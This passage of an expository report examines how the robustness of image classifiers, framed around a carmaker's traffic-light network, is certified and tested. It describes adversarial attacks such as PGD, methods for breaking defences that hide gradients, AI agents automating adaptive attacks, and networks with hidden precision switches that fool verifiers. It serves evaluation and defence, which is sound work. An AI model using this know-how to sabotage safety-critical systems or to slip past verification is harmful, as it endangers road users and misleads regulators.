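Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness, including LipNeXt. The largest improvement in each paper ranges from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers reports a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. Their experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because it used small networks with ordinary training, and specially trained or Lipschitz networks may vary less from seed to seed. Still, without confidence intervals, readers cannot tell whether LipNeXt's half-point lead over BRONet would hold with another seed.

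A developer might respond by training ten networks and keeping the best. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images into halves and checking whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. For digits the correlation was at least 96.6%. For frost it ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%, depending on the limit. The weakest correlations are hard to interpret because each half has only 50 images, so chance can shift a network's share by around 7 points, about as much as the frost networks differed from each other. But a developer with a small test set would face the same uncertainty.

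An authority approves one particular set of weights. A valid certificate for those weights stays valid regardless of what training with other random seeds would have produced. But a published result for the same architecture and training method is only weak evidence about the carmaker's own network, so that network needs its own verification run.

Choosing among seeds is acceptable if the developer measures the chosen network again on images that played no part in the choice, and reports that result. Suppose the carmaker's certified accuracy of 62% was the best of ten networks on the same 1,000 images. Part of that figure is probably luck. With 1,000 fresh images, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, small enough for a useful comparison.

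If a carmaker adds night-time images and retrains the network after approval, ordinary accuracy may stay at 90% while certified accuracy falls by tens of percentage points. The old certificates do not apply to the new weights, so each update that changes the weights requires a new verification run.

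## How is robustness measured by attacks and tests?

Unlike a verifier, an attack runs quickly on networks of almost any size. A failed attack proves nothing about the inputs it didn't try, so its value as evidence depends on how well it searched.

### Searching for the worst input

An attacker needs a measure of how close the network is to a mistake. The usual choice is the *loss* $L(x', c)$, the same error score that training tries to reduce. It is low when the network strongly favours the correct class $c$, and it rises as another class catches up. The attacker looks for the member of the set with the highest loss:

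$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(x', c)$$

The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). For the carmaker's set, in which every number may change by up to 2 brightness steps, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random image in the set.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each number in the image whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss.
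4. If a number has now changed by more than 2 steps in total, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat, often hundreds of times.

The second toy example from the previous section shows how this can fail. In that example, $x_1$ lay between 0 and 0.5, $x_2$ lay between 0.2 and 0.7, and the smallest possible output was $y = 0.1$. Suppose an attacker wants to push $y$ below 0.15 and moves in steps of 0.1. If the search starts at $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, both inputs fall until they reach 0 and 0.2, where $y = 0.2$. The search gets stuck there because neither input can go lower and a small increase in either one raises $y$. If it starts at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, a single step reaches the true minimum of 0.1, and the attack succeeds.

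Evaluators therefore restart PGD from several random points. They can see how many restarts are enough when a model has two inputs, but not when it has the thousands of inputs in an image.

### Adversarial training

The same search can make a network more robust. *Adversarial training* attacks each batch of training images with the current weights $\theta$, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images:

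$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x', c) \right]$$

Researchers call this maximisation the *inner maximisation* because it sits inside the minimisation. A ten-step attack adds about ten passes through the network to each training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

Certified training, described in the previous section, has the same goal but uses an upper bound on the inner maximum. PGD gives a lower bound, because the worst image it finds is at most as bad as the worst one that exists. If the search is weak, the network may learn to resist only that search. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many defences which added a new technique to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They attribute this to the attacks used in training, which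 did not reliably find adversarial examples.

### The record of broken defences

A *defence* is any change to a network, its training or its input processing that is intended to make attacks fail. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. None of the nine had a certificate, and their papers claimed that they withstood an attacker who knows the weights and the defence. Seven relied on what Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call *obfuscated gradients*. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

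A defence obfuscates gradients if it hides useful search directions from PGD without removing the counterexamples. Suppose the carmaker rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classification. A tiny change in a pixel then almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences by running them normally but computing the gradient as if the rounding left the image unchanged. For defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

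The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and the attacks did not contradict its published claims.

After 2018, researchers increasingly tested their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs for one particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined from three leading conferences to well below the published figures, although nearly all had come with adaptive evaluations. Most were no more robust than an undefended baseline. The attacks needed no new techniques. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

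The thirteen-out-of-thirteen result cannot be used to estimate the failure rate of all defences, because the sample contains only one example of each idea. But Tramèr and colleagues report every defence they initially selected, and all of them had passed peer review. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

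An authority that receives a record of failed attacks should therefore ask whether the attacks worked properly. Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest they did not:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger perturbation set does not make the attack much more successful.
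- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

The last is a sign of failure because an attacker with no limits could replace a red light with a green one. Passing all these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong, but failing one is a good reason to reject the score.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD has settings, such as the step size and the number of steps, and a developer who chooses them badly will overestimate the model's robustness. AutoAttack removes most of this choice by running four attacks in a fixed configuration, including one that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had looked reliable lost a significant part of their robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

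RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts the kinds of defence that may enter, to keep out those that merely disable gradients, and accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders to correct its results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 models with ordinary networks. The last column below gives the average accuracy the RobustBench models lose on undisturbed images, relative to an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture.

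| Images and perturbation set | Models | Mean accuracy, undisturbed | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss, undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

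The best CIFAR-10 model for the 8/255 set is 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on undisturbed images. This set allows every pixel value to change by 8 steps, about four times as much as the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the LipNeXt table would allow. The best ImageNet score is less clear because Bunzel's figure captions put the top of the range at 64% for both datasets, which contradicts the 75.28% given in the text for CIFAR-10.

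A leaderboard score applies only to the set of perturbations used in the test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for small CIFAR-10 networks at several perturbation limits. With standard adversarial training, accuracy fell from 47.0% at 8/255 to 33.3% at 12/255 and 22.3% at 16/255. With a faster variant called FreeAT, it fell from 40.2% to 28.0% and then to zero at the same limits, and the first two figures give no reason to expect the zero. The shape of the set can also matter, since training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

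### Re-tests since 2025

Much recent work concerns *purification*, which cleans an image before classifying it. A typical purifier adds noise to the image, then removes the noise in many steps with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures. The developer can keep using an ordinary, accurate classifier on the cleaned image. To get an exact gradient, an attacker has to work back through every cleaning step, which takes a lot of memory, so early evaluators used approximations.

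DiffPure, an influential purifier from 2022, originally reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked it with exact gradients, saving memory by recomputing each cleaning step when the gradient reached it, and accuracy fell to 42.75%. Earlier estimates were similar. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports 46.84% under a full-gradient attack, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate estimate of 45.83%. AutoAttack results alone do not establish how robust such defences are, since *AMRM-Pure* (2026) points to several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated their robustness.

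The most extreme case is CLIPure, a purifier published at ICLR in 2025. It cleans an image by running a short optimisation, and its paper reported 91.1% and 88.0% for two versions. *TARO* (2026) traces both figures to a default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The setting cut the link between the attacker's image and the cleaning steps, so the attack could not account for how the cleaning would respond. With the link restored, both versions scored 0.0%.

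*TARO* also proposes a rival purifier and claims about 88% for it, well above anything in the RobustBench ranking. That figure comes from an attack with a simplified gradient. Under an attack on the full cleaning process, run on 128 images, the basic version of the purifier dropped from 88.3% to 71.1%, while a hybrid version stayed at about 87%. Given the record, it would be unwise to rely on the hybrid's score until independent researchers have tried to break it.

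| Defence on CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Earlier score | Score after a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| CLIPure, first version | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIPure, second version | 88.0% | 0.0% |
| TARO, basic version | 88.3% | 71.1% |

So the pattern persists, at least for purifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences, and names adversarial training as one of the few methods that withstand them.

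Attackers make mistakes as well. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that their attack reduced the robustness of a defence called a multi-resolution self-ensemble to almost zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) claims that the attack code exceeded the limit of 8 brightness steps, in one example by a factor of ten, and that the defence keeps meaningful robustness within the limit. A tester can rule out this error by checking that no pixel value in any counterexample differs from the original image by more than the limit.

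Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The AutoAdvExBench experiment tested this by giving AI agents the description and code of each defence. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations, and another broke 75% of 24 simplified teaching versions. Those agents used language models that are now badly out of date, so today's agents may break a much higher share. If so, developers testing a system before approval and saboteurs targeting it afterwards can both run many more adaptive attacks.

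A better attack could lower the carmaker's 72%, but not below the certified 62%. The published defences in this record had no certified minimum.

### Tests without an adversary

An undefended network can do badly under attack and still cope reasonably well with ordinary disturbances. CIFAR-10-C, a *common-corruption benchmark*, adds synthetic noise, blur, weather and other damage to the CIFAR-10 test images. *TARO* includes results for an undefended network that correctly classified 95.2% of undisturbed images, none under attack, and an average of 76.3% across five kinds of corruption.

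| Corruption | Ordinary network | With the basic TARO purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.6% | 92.0% |
| Elastic distortion | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| JPEG compression | 75.8% | 90.5% |
| Snow | 83.5% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| Average | 76.3% | 89.1% |

The average weights every corruption equally, regardless of how often a car encounters it. It also hides that the purifier made the network slightly worse at handling changes in brightness. A carmaker should look at the separate rows and identify which corruptions fall within its operational design domain (ODD).

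Simulation can reproduce road conditions more closely. A common model of fog mixes the true colour of each pixel with the colour of the fog, and the share of the true colour shrinks with distance. In fog with a visibility of about 100 m, an object 50 m away keeps only about 22% of its contrast. If the fog has a brightness of 180, a dark pixel on that object rises from 40 to about 149, a change of 109 steps, which is far outside the 2-step set. The same simulator can imitate sensor faults such as dead pixels, frozen frames or a dirty lens, which would be expensive or dangerous to produce in traffic.

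The simple fog model leaves out the glow around a lamp, the droplets on the lens and the camera's automatic exposure, and any of these could matter more than lost contrast for a traffic light. Engineers can check a simulator by photographing the same junction in clear weather and in real fog, adding simulated fog to the clear image, and comparing the network's errors on the two foggy versions. If the errors differ, even thousands of simulated images provide little evidence of how the network performs in real fog.

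Physical trials avoid the problem by putting real objects in front of the real camera. They are also the right test for an attacker with tape or paint, whose pattern has to work from many angles and distances and in changing light. Researchers have studied physical attacks less than pixel changes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 classical attack methods and marks only two as physical, although its table mainly collects digital attacks. The section on vehicle regulators covers trials with altered traffic signs.

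### What makes a test campaign credible

Test results are evidence of how a system behaves on the road only if the tests resemble the conditions there. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of runway detection. Developers cannot specify in text or a model every way a runway may look in all weather and light, so they collect images instead. They must then describe the operational design domain (ODD) as thoroughly as necessary and show that the images represent it correctly and sufficiently.

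Testing every combination of conditions in the ODD takes many images. Suppose the carmaker's ODD has five kinds of weather, four levels of light, six distances and five designs of traffic light. That makes 600 combinations. A test set of 1,000 images would average fewer than two per combination, and 40,000 km of normal driving would mostly add images of clear days. A reasonable compromise is to cover every pair of conditions, such as fog with each level of light. This takes at least 30 scenes, because there are 30 pairs of distance and design, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined. The carmaker should report which combinations have no images along with the score.

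The test data must also be independent of the training data. Vidot and colleagues describe a split into three sets, one for fitting the weights, one for tuning the design and one for the final test. Randomly splitting video frames does not achieve independence, since frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Each drive, and preferably each town, should go entirely into one set. Synthetic disturbances need similar separation, because a network trained on one fog simulator may do well on more images from that simulator but badly in real fog.

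Fixing the test plan in advance prevents bias from choices made after seeing the results. Engineers could otherwise find a plausible reason to exclude a drive on which their network did poorly, stop testing after a good week, or choose the perturbation limit at which the network looks best. The plan should therefore state the test conditions, the number of images, the grounds for excluding any, and the passing score.

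This creates a conflict for attacks, because an attack that the tester fixes before studying the defence tends to fail. The carmaker could resolve it by fixing the perturbation set, the pass mark and a minimum effort, while leaving the testers free to change their methods. For each image, only the most successful attack would count. The testers should come from outside the development team and have an incentive to break the defence.

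A minimum attack effort matters because an attack that stops too early can overstate robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers for AI agents that read web pages. When the attack ran for longer, one purifier lost 2.5 points of accuracy and another lost 15, although with only 20 pages the second figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 30. The study also raised the limit on pixel changes to 128 brightness steps, which is enough to turn any page a uniform grey. The two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%. Unless blind guessing would score about as well, the attack failed to find some changes that would have caused errors.

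Random defences need repeated trials too. When a purifier fails on one draw of its noise, the failure may be mostly chance, so counting every such failure overstates the attacker's success. Du and colleagues save the attacked image and run it through the purifier 50 times before deciding whether the attack succeeded.

### The case for empirical evidence

Despite this record, one reason for an authority to accept attacks and tests is that they work on products too large for any verifier. A tester only needs to run the system and sometimes compute gradients. A carmaker can test the camera, the network, the brakes and the software that combines successive frames as one system, and measure whether the car stops. A certificate for the classifier covers only one of these components.

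Another reason to test is that many disturbances have no usable formula. Nobody has mathematically defined the set of all images of a traffic light seen through a wet windscreen with the sun low behind the light, but a test driver can record some. Tests also run on the hardware that the customer will receive. The car's chip may store the weights with fewer digits than the engineers' computers do, and its camera may sharpen or compress each image. A road test includes these effects even if the engineers have forgotten them.

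Tests cover only a sample of the conditions a system may face. For weather and sensor noise, this only raises the question of how large a representative sample must be. The limitation is much more serious for deliberate attacks, because even a hundred failed attacks are not a random sample of the attacks people will invent later. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

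## What does a robustness certificate leave unproved?

A valid certificate rules out every attack within its perturbation set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the carmaker's certificates cover small pixel changes to 620 stored images and were calculated for an idealised network, while the authority has to judge a real program that interprets new images on the road.

### Pixel bounds and real hazards

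Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible. People who stream boxing matches illegally can crop or re-film the picture, because their viewers tolerate it. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Yet well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small distance of the original.

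Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of visible change. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it may raise a pixel at the edge of a lit lamp from 20 to 220, an increase of a hundred times the carmaker's limit. A car also has to cope with signs that the wind has blown over and with a detector that misses some ordinary signs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a classifier is better if it resists tiny changes but recognises fewer unaltered signs. This objection applies to certified training, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

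Small bounds on pixel changes fit a few hazards, such as the error from rounding each brightness value to a whole step. For larger disturbances, researchers have tried to certify robustness over sets of inputs that describe the hazard.

Fog is a fairly easy case in theory. In the simple fog model from the previous section, a single number $t$, the share of the true colour that remains, determines the foggy image if the whole scene is at one distance. A pixel of brightness 40 becomes $180 - 140t$ in fog of brightness 180. A developer can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer and use a verifier to prove that the answer stays "red" for every $t$ from 1 down to 0.22. Pixels may change by far more than 2 steps, but the possible images form only a line through the space of images, which is much easier to search than a ball with thousands of dimensions. The proof would cover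 only the formula, so droplets on the lens would still need tests. Glare is harder to express as a formula because it depends on the lens, the exposure and the position of the sun.

If no formula describes a distortion, a generative network can produce it instead. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that joins such a network to a classifier of handwritten digits. The generator takes a clean digit and a list of numbers that control how far it slants. The verifier must show that the classifier labels the generated digit correctly for every list within a given ball. This proof does not establish whether the generator produces the distortions that real cameras record, which only testing can show.

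Certifying a model against even small camera movements is difficult. For the MetaRoom benchmark, researchers computed the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes while an indoor camera moves slightly, and gave verifiers these ranges as a box. The box also contains countless images that no camera position produces, which probably explains why the movements are so small, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Covering one degree in each direction would take 4,000 such boxes, and combining this with a shift of up to 1 cm in each direction would take 4 million.

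Randomized smoothing can cover wider angles if the developer adds noise to the angle instead of the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reported a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. However, the guarantee is statistical, and rotating a flat picture is simpler than turning a camera in a three-dimensional scene.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) certifies images against stickers with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely hides a patch of a given size, wherever it is. It certifies an image if the classifier answers correctly with every possible pair of masks applied. In use, the program first applies each mask alone. If all the answers for a certified image agree, they are correct, because one mask hid the patch. If they disagree, the program re-tests each minority answer by adding every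 second mask in turn. A wrong answer fails this test when the second mask hides the patch, while a correct answer from the mask that hides the patch always passes. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, with 83.9% accuracy on undisturbed images. A patch is much closer to tape on a road sign than small pixel changes across the whole image are, but the guarantee assumes one patch of limited size and does not cover a sign that has fallen down.

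### From stored images to the whole domain

Each certificate covers one image and a limited range of changes to it. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN certified 66% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for changes of up to 2 brightness steps. These certificates would almost certainly not cover a new photograph of the same object, because ordinary sensor noise changes some pixels by more than 2 steps.

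The usual reply is that if the test images are a random sample from the operational design domain (ODD), the certified share of the sample estimates the certified share of the whole ODD. For the carmaker's 620 certified images out of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 65%. This estimate is useful, but it depends on how well the sample represents the ODD, and it does not identify which of the other images lack a certificate. The next section discusses what is needed to turn such a share into a failure rate.

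A developer can sometimes prove a property for a whole region of operation, but only if the network has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and engineers can state the property in terms of those inputs. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition take as input five numbers that describe the situation of two aircraft. An engineer can therefore specify how the network must respond throughout a range of distances and speeds, and a verifier can check every point in that range.

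The same competition includes nine control tasks with two to six variables, for which the verifier must cover the entire bounded state space. In each task, a network marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things:

- Every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraint.
- From a state marked safe, the controller always moves the system to another state marked safe.

Applying the second property repeatedly shows that a system that starts in a safe state stays safe indefinitely. This proof relies on a model of how the system moves, so an error in the model would undermine the proof.

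Nobody can write down the set of all images of a red light, so a camera network cannot have a proof of this kind. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a weaker global property, *global robustness*, which requires that any two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other receive the same class, unless the network abstains on at least one of them. A two-class network with Lipschitz constant 1 has this property if it abstains whenever its score is between $-\epsilon/2$ and $\epsilon/2$. Two inputs with opposite answers then have scores more than $\epsilon$ apart, so the inputs are also more than $\epsilon$ apart. This guarantee covers every possible image and requires no test set, but it also holds for a network that answers "red" to everything, or one that abstains whenever there is fog.

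### Stable but wrong answers

Calculating a certificate does not require the correct label. Cullen and colleagues describe a random classifier that chooses the same class with probability 0.75, whatever the input. Suppose that class is "red". With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothing formula gives a certified radius of about 0.17 for every image, including every green light.

Certified accuracy excludes predictions that are stable but wrong, but calculating it requires labels, which images on the road don't have. If a car computed a certificate for each new image, the certificate would show only that the prediction was stable, and the prediction could still be wrong.

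A proof can also miss a danger because nobody specified a property that rules it out. One competition benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A detector that also reported a non-existent pedestrian would pass, and a car might brake hard in response. A second property would fix this omission, but a verifier checks only the properties its users specify. Engineers of ordinary software face the same problem and rely on reviews of the requirements. A formal property at least gives reviewers an exact statement to criticise.

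### The proof and the program in the car

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. For example, computing $16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216$ from left to right gives 0 in single precision, a common format with about seven significant digits, and 1 in double precision.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find counterexamples to the claims of MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened a certified image until the certificate only just held, then used the verifier to find the weakest point in the perturbation set. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 around that point (on a scale where 1 is full brightness) until the real program gave a wrong answer. They tried this with 32 images from each of two collections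 and five ways of computing the network's convolutions (its weighted sums over neighbouring pixels).

| Implementation | Handwritten digits, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics chip, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics chip, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics chip, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

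They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of these successes. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was less vulnerable. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened versions, because its looser bounds leave a margin. Jia and Rinard could still make it certify a false claim by designing the network themselves.

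Rounding error can invalidate other kinds of certificate too. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, invalidated certified radii even for linear classifiers, for which the radius is exact in theory. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which ordinary randomized smoothing gives wrong certificates. Both papers propose corrected methods, and Jin and colleagues use interval arithmetic to bound the rounding error throughout the calculation.

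The order of the additions matters too, and it can change with the chip, the software library or the number of images processed together. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid switches in a digit classifier that respond to numerical precision or to the order of additions. One version was 98.11% accurate in single precision and 0.11% accurate in double precision. Another, run on a graphics chip, was 98.11% accurate when it classified images in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it classified them one at a time. Every verifier they tested missed the precision switch and the best-hidden of the three order switches, although none of their eight test environments triggered that order switch.

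These networks and images were all chosen to expose failures. *TAO* (2025) reports that the differences observed between devices are often orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bounds. If a carmaker trains its own network, rounding will probably matter only for images that barely qualify for a certificate. A hidden switch is a greater concern when the network comes from an outside supplier.

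A carmaker could ask the verifier to prove that the winning score leads by more than any possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin chosen by rule of thumb guarantees nothing, because a network can scale its scores arbitrarily. The margin has to come from a bound on the rounding error in the arithmetic that the car's chip performs. Szász and colleagues write that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if the chip always adds in the same order and the verifier matches the chip's order, precision and rounding.

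To save memory and time, developers often quantise a network, converting its weights to small whole numbers multiplied by a common scale. This usually changes the network more than rounding does, and the proof for the original weights does not cover the converted ones. In the first toy example of the certificate section, the output was $y = h_2 - 2h_1$ and its lowest value in the box was 0.1. If a very coarse conversion stored the weight 2 as 2.2, the lowest value would be −0.04, and the property would be false.

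Verifying the network after conversion solves this problem. Whole-number arithmetic can even help by removing rounding errors, so that the verifier and the car can compute exactly the same results. Jia and Rinard explain that if every exact result is a multiple of some step, and the accumulated error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

The program that compiles the network for the car's chip may also merge layers or reorder sums. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested whether eight tools made for ordinary software could check neural network code directly, using 912 examples with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The tools often gave incorrect results and could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. A developer therefore has to combine a proof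 about the model with tests of the compiled program on the real chip. The section on aviation covers EASA's separate objective for preserving the model's properties through compilation.

### Faulty verifiers and tool qualification

Verifiers are large programs and also contain ordinary bugs. If a verifier reports a proof and no attack finds a counterexample, there is usually no independent way to check the proof. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and to resist attacks elsewhere. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts had failed to find. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these cases must be wrong.

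α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, both reported false proofs for networks that average values over small windows. Both used the same library, which wrongly assumed that the distance between windows always equals their width. The library's developers have fixed the bug. A 2023 version of a verifier called Marabou gave false proofs in 29 of 30 cases on three other networks, perhaps because of a problem with an external solver. The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT gave none, but neither could handle the two transformer networks in the benchmark. An authority might treat agreement between two verifiers as confirmation, but here two of the best tools agreed because they shared the faulty code.

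In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances. PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. These counts are hard to convert into an error rate for proofs because they include counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply, and because a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample.

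Aviation already has a procedure, called *tool qualification*, for tools that may contain errors. It is set out in DO-330 (2011), a companion to the software standard DO-178C. An applicant must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output in another way. The evidence required depends on the software level and on the harm the tool could do. A code generator can insert an error into the aircraft's software, so for the highest software level it needs TQL-1, the strictest of five qualification levels. A verifier can at worst miss an error that is already there, so it usually needs only TQL-5, the lightest. If the applicant also uses the verifier's proofs to justify dropping other work, such as some of the tests, the requirement for the two highest software levels rises to TQL-4.

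At TQL-5, the applicant states what the tool must do in its working environment and tests that it does so. For a neural-network verifier, the statement could list the permitted layer types, network sizes and number formats, and the tests could include planted counterexamples for each. The list must be detailed, because tests in which the averaging windows neither overlap nor leave gaps would have missed the averaging bug.

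Qualification makes a false proof less likely but cannot exclude one. A stronger approach is for the verifier to output its proof so that a much smaller program can check it. The applicant could then concentrate on qualifying the checker. Some verifiers can already do this, and the competition's organisers call it a long-term goal for all participants.

### Does certification create false security?

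Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness may currently provide more "security theater" than security. One of their main objections, which they call the paradox of detection without distinction, is that a certificate doesn't show whether an input has been attacked. It guarantees that the network gives the same class to every input within a certain distance of the certified one, but the certified input may itself be the product of an attack. For example, if an attacker changes an image of a red light by 10 steps per pixel and this moves it deep into the region that the network classifies as green, the altered image can receive a certificate for "green".

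Defenders of certification can answer that it is meant only to show which correct answers an attacker within the limit cannot change, not to detect attacks. Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual interpretation works if the true class is known, as it is in academic tests, but they object that the true class is unknown when a system is deployed.

Even there, a certificate is more informative than they suggest. If the car receives an image $x'$ with a certified radius of $\epsilon$, and attackers can change images by at most $\epsilon$, then the original image $x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x'$, so the certificate covers it and $f(x) = f(x')$. The car cannot determine whether someone altered the image, or whether the network would have classified the original correctly, but any alteration made no difference to the answer. This argument holds only if the attacker stays within $\epsilon$,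 and the attacker in the red-light example exceeded the carmaker's limit of 2 steps. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real attackers stay inside the perturbation set, a question Gilmer and colleagues raised in 2018. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about rotations, and about attackers who measure their changes with a different norm.

They also warn that certificates can help attackers, because anyone who knows the radius knows where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is sensible, but the damage is limited because knowing the radius cannot create a counterexample inside the certified ball, though it may speed up a search outside.

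They also worry that a company may neglect its other protections if it believes it has a guarantee. They support this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical privacy guarantee that some companies could adopt just for show. They grant that partial protection is still an improvement, but think users are likely to misunderstand it. A regulator who can ask for the perturbation set and the rest of the evidence seems less likely to do so. The word "certified" could still confuse people in aviation, where it normally means that an authority has approved the product. The carmaker could avoid this confusion by reporting that, for 620 of 1,000 test images, α,β-CROWN proved the answer stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2 brightness steps, using the same converted weights that run in the car.

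## How much testing does a failure-rate target require?

Many safety targets are failure rates, such as one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The most direct way to check whether a system meets such a target is to run it for a long time and count its failures.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each hour of operation. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If testers see no failures, they can reject any value of $p$ that would have made this result very unlikely. For 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most $\alpha = 0.05$, so they need

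$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One system, day and night | 1,000 copies, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
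| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

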